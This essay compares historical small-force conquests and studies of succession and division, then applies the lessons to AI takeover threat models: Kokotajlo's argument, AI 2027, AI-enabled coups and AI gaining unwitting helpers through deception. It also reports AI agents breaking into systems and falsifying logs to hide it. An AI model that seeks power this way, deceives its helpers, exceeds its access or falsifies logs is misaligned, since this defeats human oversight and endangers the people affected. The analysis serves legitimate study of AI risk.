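| Kongo, 1670 | Succession war | After the first Portuguese victory, before the second invasion | Yes | Failed | Medium |
| Mapuche, from 1550 | No central ruler | Before | Yes | Held out until the nineteenth century | High |
| Itza Maya, 1697 | Opposing factions and a hostile neighbour | Partly after Spanish pressure began | Yes | Fell after 170 years | Low |

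Whether small forces did better against divided or united opponents in these cases depends on how the Tarascan state and Malacca, the two hardest to code, are classified. The count leaves out Japan, where nobody attempted conquest, and the Mapuche and Itza, who do not fit the categories. It adds Mexico, Peru and Bengal in 1757, along with the Company's failure of 1686–1690 against a Bengal that still obeyed the emperor. If the Tarascan state and Malacca count as united, small forces won four out of seven times against divided opponents and two out of three times against united ones. If both count as divided, the figures are six out of nine and none out of one.

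### What survives of each claim

Kongo and Cambodia show that division was not sufficient for conquest. In both, invaders found a disputed throne and a claimant who would work with them, but they still lost. The invaders' problems varied from case to case. Manila could not reinforce its men in Cambodia, de Brito had too little revenue in Burma, and the Portuguese in Kongo met a well-armed opponent in a province they had expected to beat.

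The claim that division was necessary holds only in a loose form. A succession war was not necessary, because Mexico fell without one in its capital. Fragmentation was not necessary either, because the Inca empire had not broken up into independent states. Division of some kind may well have been necessary, but that claim is almost trivial, since a determined historian could probably find some division anywhere. Dion noticed the same difficulty with Skocpol's theory, where it is hard to refute a critic who thinks that anyone could find a state crisis in any country with a little looking.

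Dion nevertheless recommends taking exceptions seriously instead of dismissing them as accidents, because they can lead to a better theory. Malacca and the Tarascan state suggest one about allies, whom an invader can sometimes find outside the state he is attacking. Albuquerque had no great need of local troops because he wanted only a port, whereas Olid wanted a country and brought thousands of Mexicans with him. In none of these cases did a few hundred invaders take and keep a large inland state without many more local people fighting on their side. This claim is less trivial than the claim about division, because nearly every empire has resentful subjects, but few of those subjects are ready to join a foreign invader.

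The claim that division **raised the odds** fits most of these stories, but a few chosen cases cannot measure by how much.

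## Statistical studies of succession, division and defeat

Larger samples make it possible to estimate how much division raises the odds of defeat. Most studies that use them were designed to answer other questions, such as why some kings kept their thrones or why some countries became colonies. Each measures something close to division and something close to conquest, but none focuses on invaders with very small forces.

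### Succession rules and civil war

Kokkonen and Sundell (2014), in *Delivering Stability*, compared 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800, grouping the states by their rule of succession. Under primogeniture, the eldest son inherited the throne. Under election, leading nobles chose the ruler, usually from the royal family. Under agnatic seniority, common in early Poland and Russia, the ruler's next brother succeeded him.

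If a ruler names no heir, his nobles will prepare to fight over the succession, and some may strike before he dies. Naming an heir gives that person a reason to want the ruler dead, especially if the heir is a brother of about the same age, who may die first if he waits. Primogeniture should reduce both dangers, because it settles who the heir is and usually picks a son young enough to wait.

| Succession rule | Monarchs | Share deposed by domestic rivals | Average reign | Implied depositions per century |
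|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primogeniture | 451 | 16% | 21.6 years | 0.7 |
| Election | 386 | 49% | 12.4 years | 4.0 |
| Agnatic seniority | 124 | 57% | 9.1 years | 6.3 |

The last column combines the two before it. It implies that an invader who reached an elective monarchy at a random time was about five times as likely to find that nobles had just overthrown their king as one who reached a monarchy with primogeniture.

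Some of that gap could reflect other differences between the states. After allowing for parliaments, religion, foreign threats and the age of the state, Kokkonen and Sundell still found that primogeniture cut a monarch's risk of deposition by 63 per cent compared with election. Their published statistics imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of 46 to 75 per cent. When they compared only periods within the same state, the reduction was 65 per cent, with an interval of 37 to 81 per cent.

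Neither the Aztecs nor the Incas had primogeniture. Their customs were closest to election, but disputes over the throne were regular in Cuzco and rare in Tenochtitlan, so a succession rule is only a rough guide to whether a particular succession was disputed.

Showing that successions cause civil wars is harder, because a civil war can also kill a king. Kokkonen and Sundell dealt with this in a later article by using only monarchs' natural deaths, in 28 European states over 800 years. Successions substantially increased the risk of civil war, according to the article's abstract, quoted by Opalo (2020) in *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe*. Succession wars declined drastically when hereditary monarchies replaced elective ones.

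Kokkonen, Krishnarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Blood Is Thicker than Water*, found that relatives protected monarchs against challenges from the nobility in 27 European monarchies. Male relatives also reduced the risk of civil war, even though a larger family supplied more possible claimants to the throne. If the same was true in western Mexico, the Tarascan king Tzintzicha weakened his position when he had his brothers killed.

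### From a vacant throne to foreign conquest

Successions in Europe led to international wars as well as civil wars, according to *The perennial problem of succession* (OUPblog, 2022), by a co-author of Kokkonen and Sundell. But a royal death can lead to a foreign war without dividing the country. Benzell and Cooke's *A Network of Thrones* (2018) linked royal family trees to European wars between 1495 and 1918. When someone who connected several royal houses died for reasons unrelated to politics, wars became substantially more frequent and lasted longer. Benzell and Cooke attribute this to the loss of family ties between rulers and present evidence against other explanations.

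The 2014 study's comparison of which states survived until 1801 bears more directly on conquest. Foreign enemies conquered one of the 19 states that practised primogeniture throughout their existence (Mallorca) and nine of the 11 that never adopted it. Eight more of the 19 lost their independence peacefully by uniting with another state. If succession rules made no difference and each state's fate were independent of the others', a gap this large would occur by chance about once in 28,000 times.

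The fates of these states were not independent, however. The Ottomans took Constantinople, Serbia and Bosnia within about ten years, and also subdued Wallachia and Moldavia. They used large armies, and Ottoman princes also fought each other for the throne. In Anglo-Saxon England, also among the nine, a disputed succession brought on the Norman invasion of 1066, but William's army was roughly as large as the English army at Hastings.

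Kokkonen and Sundell call their evidence on state survival tentative, and another of their results complicates it. At first, adopting primogeniture made foreign enemies more likely to depose the monarch, perhaps because it put inexperienced kings in charge of wars. It became an advantage only after 200 to 300 years. If undisputed succession protected a country mainly by denying invaders local allies, the benefit should have appeared much sooner. The delay suggests that stable succession helped by giving rulers time to build stronger states.

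Smith (2025), in *Storm from the Steppes*, extended the comparison to more than 300 dynasties in Europe and Asia between 1000 and 1799. Rulers reigned for about 15 years on average where a single son normally inherited and about six years elsewhere. Smith then estimated how likely each dynasty was to fall in a given century to a conqueror who did not practise father-to-son succession.

Where no armies of Inner Asian cavalry were active nearby, dynasties with father-to-son succession were less likely than others to be conquered. Their advantage shrank as battles involving such armies became more common. Smith estimated that each one-unit rise in the logarithm of the number of these battles raised the chance of conquest by 12 to 14 percentage points, assuming the same effect for both kinds of dynasty.

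Smith argues that mounted warriors could easily leave a leader who lost, so their coalitions needed proven adult commanders, and open competition for the throne tended to produce them. This competition shortened reigns and often broke up empires, but it also made those empires better at conquest. His results are evidence against any simple link between disputed thrones and military weakness, and they fit the observation that the Inca civil war left Atahualpa with veteran troops.

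Most European conquests would not count in this test, because European monarchies generally passed the throne from father to son. Smith suggests that insecure successions in the Middle East and parts of India made colonial conquest easier, but he raises this as a subject for future research. Because his study measures a dynasty's customs, it does not test whether a small invasion was more likely to succeed if it arrived during a succession war. The other studies of succession do not test this either.

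### Which countries Europeans colonised

Ertan, Putterman and Fiszbein (2012), in *Determinants and Economic Consequences of Colonization*, studied 111 countries outside Europe, of which western European powers colonised 92. They asked whether a country's development by 1500 predicted if and when it became a colony, after allowing for its distance from Europe, latitude and malaria.

| Average before 1500 | Colonised before 1842 | Colonised from 1842 | Never colonised |
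|---|---|---|---|
| State history, from 0 to 1 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Technology, from 0 to 1 | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| Centuries since farming began | 31 | 41 | 70 |

The averages rise steadily from left to right, but the separate effect of state history is uncertain. In the 2012 estimates, raising state history by one standard deviation halved the odds of colonisation, with a 95 per cent interval from a 77 per cent reduction to an 8 per cent increase. Among countries that were colonised, the same rise delayed colonisation by about 40 years for a country colonised around 1770, with an interval of roughly 10 to 70 years. When Ertan and his co-authors also included technology and the age of farming, they could no longer distinguish either effect of state history from zero. Countries with a long history of statehood also tended to have a long history of farming and advanced technology, so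 the effects of the three are hard to separate.

The published version, *Who was colonized and when* (Ertan, Fiszbein and Putterman, 2016), reached the same broad conclusion. Countries with more technology and longer histories of farming and statehood were less likely to be colonized, and those that were colonized generally became colonies later. The result held with other measures of early development and with methods meant to rule out some alternative explanations.

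But a state with a long history can still be divided when an invader arrives. The usual index of state history gives points for whether a government above the tribal level existed, whether its rule was local or foreign, and how much of the modern country it ruled. *State History Index, with the discounting rates 10%*, a data page from QoG, a research institute in Gothenburg, sets out these criteria for one version of the index. A local government that ruled more than half the territory gets full marks even if two brothers were fighting over its throne. The third criterion may reflect some fragmentation, but it also lowers the score of any empire that was small compared with the modern country.

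The 2012 study also stopped counting state history in 1500, so the index does not cover the Inca succession war or the break-up of the Mughal empire. Ertan and his co-authors attribute the fall of the Aztecs and Incas to their lack of steel weapons and other technologies. They mention declining organisation only as one reason why some Asian states fell later. Their results are good evidence that more developed societies resisted colonisation better, but provide very little evidence about division.

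### Armies with unequal soldiers

Jason Lyall's *Divided Armies* (2020) measures division more directly. It covers 250 conventional wars fought between 1800 and 2011, including many fought by non-Western states that older lists omit. For each army, Lyall recorded each ethnic group's share of the soldiers and how the state had treated that group before the war. A group scores 0 if its members were full citizens, 0.5 if they faced discrimination and 1 if the state used violence against them. Lyall multiplied each group's score by its share of the army and added up the results.

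If 60 per cent of an army's soldiers come from a favoured group and 40 per cent from a group that the state has repressed, the army scores 0.4. If the second group faced only discrimination, it scores 0.2.

Armies with higher inequality scores suffered more desertion and defection and heavier losses relative to the enemy. They were also more likely to post units behind their own lines to shoot soldiers who fled. Lyall's scores are based on unequal treatment before the fighting, so defeat could not have caused it. This avoids much of the circularity of inferring resentment from defection.

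His comparison of individual wars includes the Russian campaign against Kokand, a state in Central Asia. In 1865 about 1,900 Russian troops took Tashkent from Kokand against perhaps 30,000 defenders. The Russians had about 6 per cent of the defenders' strength, so this was close to a small-force conquest. But Kokand also had old weapons and was at war with neighbouring Bukhara, so the case alone cannot show how much unequal treatment mattered.

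Lyall's measure covers people inside an army, so it would include provincial conscripts but miss an independent enemy such as Tlaxcala. A high score would not always mean early collapse, since subjects who had good reason to hate Inca rule still filled Huascar's armies. His study is stronger evidence that division raises the odds of defeat than the work on succession or colonisation, but most of the wars he studied were between armies much closer in size than Pizarro's and Atahualpa's.

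### Holding a country after entering it

Studies of occupation and regime change begin after the invader has won, so they can help to show whether political division helped him stay, but not whether it helped him win.

In *Occupational Hazards* (2008), David Edelstein examined military occupations since 1815 in which the occupier did not claim permanent sovereignty. He counted an occupation as a success if the occupier could leave without a new threat developing there. Most occupations failed. Occupiers did best where the population feared someone else more than it feared them, as many West Germans and Japanese feared the Soviet Union after 1945.

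Fear of a third party may also help explain why the Nizam of Hyderabad paid for Company troops on his territory a few years after the Marathas attacked him. This kind of division, between the occupied country and its neighbours, differs from a quarrel inside the country, which an occupier may have to use troops to suppress.

Alexander Downes's *Catastrophic Success* (2021) covers about 120 leaders whom outside powers removed over the past two centuries. Countries were more likely to have a civil war in the decade after such a removal, and the leaders whom foreigners installed were more likely to lose power by force. Downes gives two reasons. The defeated army may scatter and become an insurgency, as happened after the American invasion of Afghanistan in 2001. An imposed ruler must also satisfy both his foreign patron and his own people, who want different things.

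Manco Inca and Mir Qasim of Bengal fit the second explanation. Both ended up fighting the invaders who had enthroned them, and both lost because by then the invaders had more soldiers, money or local allies than when they first arrived. Revolt is therefore a normal risk of ruling through a puppet, but it need not end the conquest.

Outside powers often choose countries that are already unstable, so some of those civil wars might have happened anyway. Downes tried to allow for this by comparing similar countries. His results are consistent with Machiavelli's warning that the lords who help a conqueror enter a country may later make it hard to hold.

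Tanisha Fazal's *State Death* (2007) covers 207 states that existed at some time between 1816 and 2000. Of these, 66 lost their independence, 50 of them by force. States that lay between two rivals were especially vulnerable, because each rival feared that the other would take them first. Violent state death almost stopped after 1945. Some of the 66 states later regained their independence, including several that Germany had occupied in the Second World War, so a successful invasion is weak evidence of lasting control.

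Fazal's explanation depends on a state's location, so it does not directly support the claim that internal division was necessary for conquest. The two explanations are hard to separate in Poland's case, because it had both powerful neighbours on several sides and an elective monarchy when those neighbours partitioned it in the eighteenth century.

### Why a direct test is difficult

Suppose that small invasions succeed 10 per cent of the time against united states and 30 per cent of the time against divided ones. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, a researcher would need about 62 invasions of each kind. Mexico, Peru, Bengal and the comparison cases provide only ten attempts, and their coding is disputed. Adding wars between large armies would provide more cases, but division may have a different effect in those wars.

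Causation can also run from invasion to division. In the study of European monarchs, each additional foreign deposition in a state during a century was associated with a 39 per cent higher risk that a monarch's own subjects would overthrow him, with an interval of 20 to 61 per cent. Foreign pressure may have split the elite, or weak states may have suffered from both problems. A dataset with only one entry per century would also make it hard to tell whether a quarrel had invited an invader or the invader had started the quarrel.

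Using natural deaths solves part of this problem in Europe. A researcher could apply the same method to conquest by comparing invasions that came soon after a ruler's natural death with those that came mid-reign. Huayna Capac's death would qualify only if its cause was local, and Cuitlahuac's would not qualify.

The records are uneven. Kokkonen and Sundell began in the year 1000 because reliable sources before then are scarce, and had complete information for only 858 of their 961 monarchs. The colonisation study used modern countries with more than half a million people. Bangladesh and Pakistan therefore appear separately, with colonisation dates of 1757 and 1849, while Mysore has no entry of its own. Guatemala, Honduras and Nicaragua also have separate entries, all dated 1524, although the same wave of Spanish expansion reached all three.

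Lists of states have a similar problem. Fazal's list starts in 1816, when the conquests of Mexico and Peru were long over and that of India was nearly complete. A later list with looser entry rules has 363 states for 1816 to 2011, compared with her 207. Nobody knows how many small states disappeared in earlier centuries without leaving enough documents to show whether they were united.

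## Whether the present world offers openings to an outside power

In the autumn of 2001 the United States overthrew the government of Afghanistan with about as many men on the ground as Pizarro had at Cajamarca. On 19 October two twelve-man special forces teams joined the Northern Alliance, a coalition that was losing a civil war to the Taliban. Small Wars Journal reports that ten teams were working with Afghan militias within a month and that the Taliban lost Kandahar, their last major city, on 7 December. By its count, the Taliban suffered about 3,500 casualties, and the Americans and their Afghan allies suffered 52.

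Counts of the Americans in the 2001 Afghan campaign vary. A Hoover Institution essay (2018) puts them at fewer than 200 special forces and CIA personnel, working with a few thousand Northern Alliance fighters. *Winning With Allies* (Andres, Wills and Griffith, 2005) says that about fifty special forces soldiers did a job that planners had expected to require 50,000 ground troops. These figures exclude the aircrews and the people on the ships and bases that supported them, and the campaign counts as a small-force conquest only if those people are left out.

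The Afghan opening was closest to a succession war, because both sides claimed to be the government of one state. It also involved something like tributary resentment, since many Tajiks, Uzbeks and Hazaras objected to rule by the mostly Pashtun Taliban. But division had not been enough to bring the Taliban down. According to HistoryNet, before the Americans arrived the Taliban had more men and better tanks and artillery, and had pushed the Northern Alliance into a corner of the north-east. Like Tlaxcala, the Alliance had fought its enemy for years without coming close to winning.

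American analysts disagreed about what the newcomers had added. Many credited precision bombing. They thought the bombs did the killing, so the United States could repeat the method nearly anywhere, with almost any local militia as an ally. Sceptics thought the victory was a fluke that depended on unskilled opponents and an Afghan habit of changing sides. Biddle (2002), in *Afghanistan and the Future of Warfare*, rejected both views after interviewing 46 participants and inspecting the battlefields. He found that al-Qaeda fighters repeatedly survived the bombing and that ground troops had to overrun them. He also found that most Afghan defections came after the Taliban had begun to lose, so they did not cause the victory but resulted from it.

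Biddle's account suggests that air power multiplies the strength of the army it supports. Suppose the Alliance had a third of the Taliban's strength. The formula x²/(x² + y²), where x is the Alliance's strength and y the Taliban's, would give it a 10 per cent chance of winning alone. If bombing tripled its strength, the chance would rise to 50 per cent, and if bombing multiplied it by five, to 74 per cent. Bombing would have nothing to multiply without an army on the ground, so an outsider relying on air power needs an ally who already has soldiers, and against determined opponents those soldiers must be good.

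Andres and colleagues thought the military had been too pessimistic about using the method elsewhere. Biddle answered in *Allies, Airpower, and Modern Warfare* that the method was of more limited use. Libya in 2011 supports both sides. Rebels with NATO air support overthrew Muammar Gaddafi, but it took them about seven months, and the country later split between rival governments.

Andres and colleagues also expected the method to ease the move to stability and democracy by strengthening local allies. That did not happen in Afghanistan. According to the Hoover essay, as many as 130,000 coalition troops and 300,000 Afghan soldiers and police could not defeat an estimated 30,000 insurgents. In February 2020 the United States agreed with the Taliban to withdraw. In August 2021 the Taliban took most of the provincial capitals in under two weeks, and on the 15th they entered Kabul while the last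 American troops were leaving. Many government soldiers surrendered or made deals without a fight, and this bandwagoning completed the Taliban's victory as it had completed the American one in 2001.

The Americans always meant to leave Afghanistan, and Afghans knew it. A local lord in Peru who was deciding whom to support could expect the Spaniards to still be there in ten years, because they meant to stay.

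### How divided the world is

Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026), a summary of the most widely used data on armed conflict, counts 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since records began in 1946. Eight were between states, up from two in 2023. The rest were between governments and rebels, according to WNYC's *Conflicts on rise globally, highest level since WWII, data shows*. Organised violence killed about 244,600 people in 2025.

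There are fewer openings than these numbers suggest. The Uppsala researchers count a conflict once it causes 25 battle deaths in a year, and only 13 of the 65 reached the 1,000 deaths that define a war. The war between Russia and Ukraine accounted for about 62 per cent of all battle deaths. There are also more than twice as many states as in 1946, so rebels have more governments to fight.

*Conflict trends* (Rustad 2026) places the 65 conflicts in 35 countries, about 18 per cent of the world's roughly 195. That share happens to be close to the chance of finding the Inca throne in dispute in a random year, but most of these conflicts are small revolts that do not threaten the capital. DW also reports 75 conflicts in 2025 with no government on either side, a category that includes wars between drug cartels.

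| Kind of division | Close present-day examples | Important difference from the conquests |
|---|---|---|
| Tributary resentment | Ethnic armies fighting the government of Myanmar | Some rebels already have foreign patrons |
| Succession war | Sudan, where two generals who had shared power have fought since 2023 | Other countries are already involved |
| Fragmentation | Russia and Ukraine, both once parts of the Soviet Union; India and Pakistan, both once parts of British India | At least one side has nuclear weapons |

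The rivalry between the United States and China is harder to classify, but it is closer to the hostility between the Marathas and Mysore than to fragmentation, because the two countries were never parts of one empire. The Marathas and Mysore were separate powers, and each had reasons to fear the other more than a newcomer.

Succession is unsettled in some powerful states. China removed the limit on presidential terms in 2018, and Russia changed its constitution in 2020 so that Vladimir Putin could stay until 2036. Putin and Xi Jinping are both in their seventies, and neither has an obvious heir. This could give an outside power an opening in the future, whereas Pizarro arrived in Peru just after two armies had fought over the throne. The closest either country has recently come to such a conflict was in June 2023, when the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin mutinied and marched on Moscow.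 He called off the march within about a day.

### What has changed since 1532

Nationalism makes resentment less useful to an invader than it was. Nahuas in 1519 did not think of themselves as one people, so a Tlaxcalan who helped to destroy Tenochtitlan was not betraying his own people. Most people now learn at school that they belong to a nation. Two modern invaders identified real divisions but misjudged how people would act on them. When Saddam Hussein invaded Iran in 1980, he expected the Arabs of the border province of Khuzestan to rise for him, and most did not. In 2022 Russian planners expected much of Russian-speaking eastern Ukraine to accept their army, but cities such as Kharkiv fought it.

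News also travels faster now, so rulers get more warnings, but they still have to judge which ones to believe. The Tarascan king had to send interpreters up a hill near Texcoco to find out what the Mexica were facing. In the winter of 2021–2022 the American government published what it knew about Russia's preparations weeks before the invasion, yet several European governments still doubted that Russia would attack.

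Nine states have nuclear weapons, and no foreign army has conquered any of them since it acquired them. This is good evidence that the weapons deter ordinary invaders, who have cities and armies to lose. They would deter an AI much less, because a government can hardly threaten a nuclear strike on data centres near its own cities.

Modern rulers can also read about Atahualpa, and one who knows the story will not walk into a foreign camp with unarmed attendants. But such knowledge doesn't always strengthen resistance. The Tarascans submitted partly because they knew what had happened to Tenochtitlan. Would-be conquerors can read the same history, and AI systems can learn it too, because developers train them on enormous quantities of human writing.

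### Kokotajlo's argument and the replies

Daniel Kokotajlo's 2020 essay is the best-known attempt to connect the conquests with AI. He lists four disadvantages that the conquerors overcame: a tiny share of the world's resources, only a modest lead in technology and cunning, little knowledge of the countries they were invading, and serious quarrels among themselves. He argues that if people conquered despite these handicaps, a small AI might too in mildly favourable circumstances.

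Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them to use it and left, even though they would have known the country much better than he did. He concludes that weapons were not enough and that Cortés also had an advantage in strategy and diplomacy. An AI with a comparable advantage would not need fantastic weapons or the power to persuade anyone of anything. Kokotajlo suggests imagining a struggle between two groups of people, one with AI advisers, in which the advised group wins and the advisers end up in charge.

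The experiment is a good argument against explaining the Spaniards' success by steel alone. But some of what Kokotajlo attributes to cunning may have come from their being strangers. Five hundred warriors from any one city would have belonged to somebody's old enemy, and other peoples would have hesitated to follow them. The Spaniards had no part in these local rivalries.

Kokotajlo's treatment of turmoil, including his withdrawn caveat about times of chaos, has a similar weakness. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that his overall opinion had not changed. Yet he still writes that the conquests succeeded largely through diplomacy, which requires people with a reason to be won over. His argument therefore no longer requires plague or civil war, which is reasonable, but it does require division in the wide sense. Almost every society is divided in that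 sense, so the condition would rarely hold an AI back, and it explains very little about why some outsiders win and others don't.

The best factual objection to Kokotajlo's argument is that other conquistadors failed, though he denies that they had many failed attempts and a few successes. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom the governor of Cuba had earlier sent to arrest Cortés, led an expedition to Florida in 1528, and only four of the roughly 300 men who marched inland survived. Hernando de Soto, one of Pizarro's captains at Cajamarca, landed in Florida in 1539 with more than 600 men. He wandered through what is now the south-eastern United States for three years and died there. About half his men eventually reached Mexico, having gained nothing.

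De Soto's failure is particularly hard to reconcile with the explanation from experience, because he had watched the seizure of Atahualpa and tried to use captured chiefs in the same way. He found many chiefdoms, often at war with each other, and no empire whose capture would give him the rest. His experience of taking over a state was therefore of little use.

Kokotajlo is also wrong that Afonso de Albuquerque had completed his plan for the Indian Ocean by 1513. That year Albuquerque tried to storm Aden, in order to close the Red Sea to Muslim merchants, and failed. An attack on Calicut in 1510 had left him badly wounded and many Portuguese dead. He still won remarkably often, and he could sail away when he lost.

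These replies do not refute the essay's main claim, which is only that small forces *occasionally* conquer large regions, as they did in the examples. The replies do make the examples much less useful for estimating how often that would happen, and Kokotajlo himself says that historical cases prove nothing about AI.

### Three recent accounts of AI and human factions

Kokotajlo returned to the subject in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published with four co-authors in April 2025. In it, rivalry between states helps AIs gain power, much as Tlaxcala's hostility to the Aztecs helped Cortés. Researchers at the leading American company find signs that their newest AI is working against them. A committee has to decide whether to stop using it, with a Chinese company only months behind. In one ending, the committee keeps using it. The American and Chinese AIs later negotiate what looks like a peace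 treaty, and both governments hand control to a jointly designed system that serves neither. In the other ending, the Americans slow down and regain control of their AI, while the Chinese AI betrays its own government.

The AIs in this scenario benefit from a rivalry they did not create. The two governments already distrust each other, and neither dares to pause. In this respect the scenario resembles the failure to balance in India.

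Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's argument relies much less on human division. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), they argue that an AI far more capable than people would win even against a united humanity. In terms of the contest formula, they think the invader's own strength is so great that allies hardly affect the result. The fictional story at the centre of the book includes human helpers, many of whom do not know what they are working for, but the argument does not depend on them. Division matters more before such an AI is built. Yudkowsky and Soares think one reckless developer anywhere would be enough to cause the disaster, so they call for an international ban that covers every country, and rivalry makes such a ban harder to reach.

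*AI-Enabled Coups*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, also from 2025, considers the danger that a small group could use AI to seize a state. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that anyone seizing a state has always needed the cooperation of many others, including soldiers who can refuse to fire and officials who can refuse to work, and that AI could replace these people. They worry about AI systems that are loyal to one leader, loyalties that a developer has hidden in a system, and a few people having sole access to the most capable AI. This danger resembles the palace plot at Plassey more than the landing in Mexico. Replacing people with AI would also remove a protection that existed in the earlier cases, which was that followers could withdraw their support. Tlaxcalan warriors left the siege of Tenochtitlan in June 1521, but machines that obeyed Cortés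 could not have done so.

Critics have disputed these accounts' assumptions about how powerful AI would become. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued in a July 2025 response to *AI 2027* that the leading AI in the scenario becomes vastly more capable while everyone else's defences barely change. He wrote that many people and governments could protect themselves if they had AI almost as good. In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish an AI's capability from its power, which people grant or withhold when they decide where to use it. They expect organisations to adopt AI slowly in fields where mistakes could do serious harm.

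Buterin's objection is strong against the particular scenario because it identifies an assumption that the result depends on. It is weaker against Yudkowsky and Soares, who would answer that a defender with an AI he doesn't understand has let in a second invader. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction is useful, but events have cast some doubt on their confidence that people will decide where AI acts. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that in 2026 nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide this by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Nobody had granted the agents that access, though breaking into a system is far from governing anything.

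### An invader from inside

AI is not an outside power in the sense that Cortés was, because companies build it, run it on their own computers, pay for its electricity and can turn it off. The Aztecs had no such control over the Spaniards.

A closer historical parallel is the armed servant. In 1250 the Mamluks, slave soldiers whom the sultans of Egypt had bought and trained, took power from the ruling dynasty. Filipe de Brito was serving the king of Arakan when he received the port that he later kept for himself. Neither the Mamluks nor de Brito had to invade, because rulers with enemies had wanted their help. Rivalry between countries can create this kind of opening even in a united one, because a government that fears its neighbour will give more authority to whatever makes it stronger.

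In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council says China's army hopes AI will help it decide faster than its opponents. He argues that without clear limits, commanders under pressure may come to rely on the AI's recommendations. They would still give the orders, just as the Mughal emperor still granted offices after 1765, while the East India Company collected Bengal's taxes in his name.

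An AI built at home would also have fewer of the difficulties that Paul MacDonald thought decisive for European conquerors. It would already know the language, and it might already work for the bankers. But it would depend on its hosts more completely than Cortés depended on Tlaxcala. Cortés survived for some days in 1521 with almost none of his allies, whereas an AI that lost its power supply would stop operating unless copies were running elsewhere.

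People might also help an AI without knowing it. The conquests are only a partial precedent for this. Siraj ud-Daula did not know which of his commanders would stand aside at Plassey, but the commanders knew, and they had said what they wanted in return. Someone who follows an AI's advice, or does paid work for a client he has never met, may not know that he has taken a side. He can't ask for towns or revenue in advance, and he need not be resentful. This kind of help depends more on a society being busy and trusting than on its being divided.

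Help won by deception is fragile, however, because a deceived helper has no reason to continue once he finds out. Tlaxcala's leaders debated their alliance with the Spanish openly in 1520 and chose to continue it after a disaster because they had their own reasons to. An AI may obtain many small services through secrecy, but helpers gained that way are a poor substitute for allies who will stay after a defeat.

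### Race or cooperation

The United States and China have taken some steps to manage the danger together. On 25 September 2026, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the Chinese government confirmed the arrangement the day after the announcement, calling it the "AI Dialogue", and both sides agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents.

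Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for such a channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when to tell each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thought the September results might be close to the most that relations would allow.

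Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out somewhat larger aims on 10 November. He expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced AI models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to Bessent, they agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the agreement or which operations count as major.

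The rivalry continued. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes hand-holding and a brief hug, along with unresolved disputes over those chips. Trump also declared that the United States opposed any global regulation of AI. Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen for a three-way meeting that produced a declaration on peace. In *Chinese diplomat hails trilateral summit as major step*, published by the Russian state agency TASS, China's ambassador to Washington called the meeting the start of a new model for coordination. Ambassadors usually praise their presidents' summits, so the remarks are evidence of little more than what China wants people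 to think about the meeting.

Whether talks can help depends on how dangerous each government thinks a race would be. Suppose each can race or slow down. If both slow down, each gets 3, and if both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. This is a prisoners' dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so a hotline would not change either country's choice.

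Now suppose that any race carries a chance q of losing control of AI, which would leave both countries with 0. Racing alone is then worth 4(1 − q). If q is above a quarter, this is less than the 3 a country gets when both slow down. Racing is still the better reply to a rival who races, so the game becomes a stag hunt, in which each country does best by matching the other's choice. If q is 30 per cent, a government should slow down only if it is at least 78 per cent sure that the other will. If q is 50 per cent, it needs to be only about 33 per cent sure.

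The invented numbers illustrate why an exchange of test results could matter more than a promise. A promise to slow down is useful only to the extent that each side trusts the other to keep it. Evidence that the technology is dangerous raises q for both sides at once, which lowers the amount of trust they need. The Marathas and Hyderabad never had comparable evidence of a shared danger, because the Company threatened its neighbours at different times and could deal with them separately.

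Cooperation between governments may become dangerous if they let AI enforce their agreements. *AI 2027* ends badly because two governments put a single system in charge of keeping the peace. A treaty that limits AI doesn't create this risk if people enforce it.

### One centre or several

John Elliott thought that the Aztec and Inca empires fell because each had a single centre of power, but the princes of India also fell, even though power was divided among them. Whether the American empires or India offer the better warning depends on how many centres of power an outsider has to defeat.

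The existence of several independent powers can hinder an outsider or help it, depending on whether it must defeat all of them or only one. If there are five powers and the outsider has a 20 per cent chance against each, it has about a 0.03 per cent chance of defeating all five and a 67 per cent chance of defeating at least one.

India was an intermediate case. The East India Company had to defeat its rivals one after another, but Bengal's revenue paid for the later wars. Suppose each victory makes the next easier, so that the chances of defeating five successive powers are 20, 40, 60, 80 and 90 per cent. The chance of defeating all five is then about 3.5 per cent, roughly a hundred times higher than if each chance stayed at 20 per cent.

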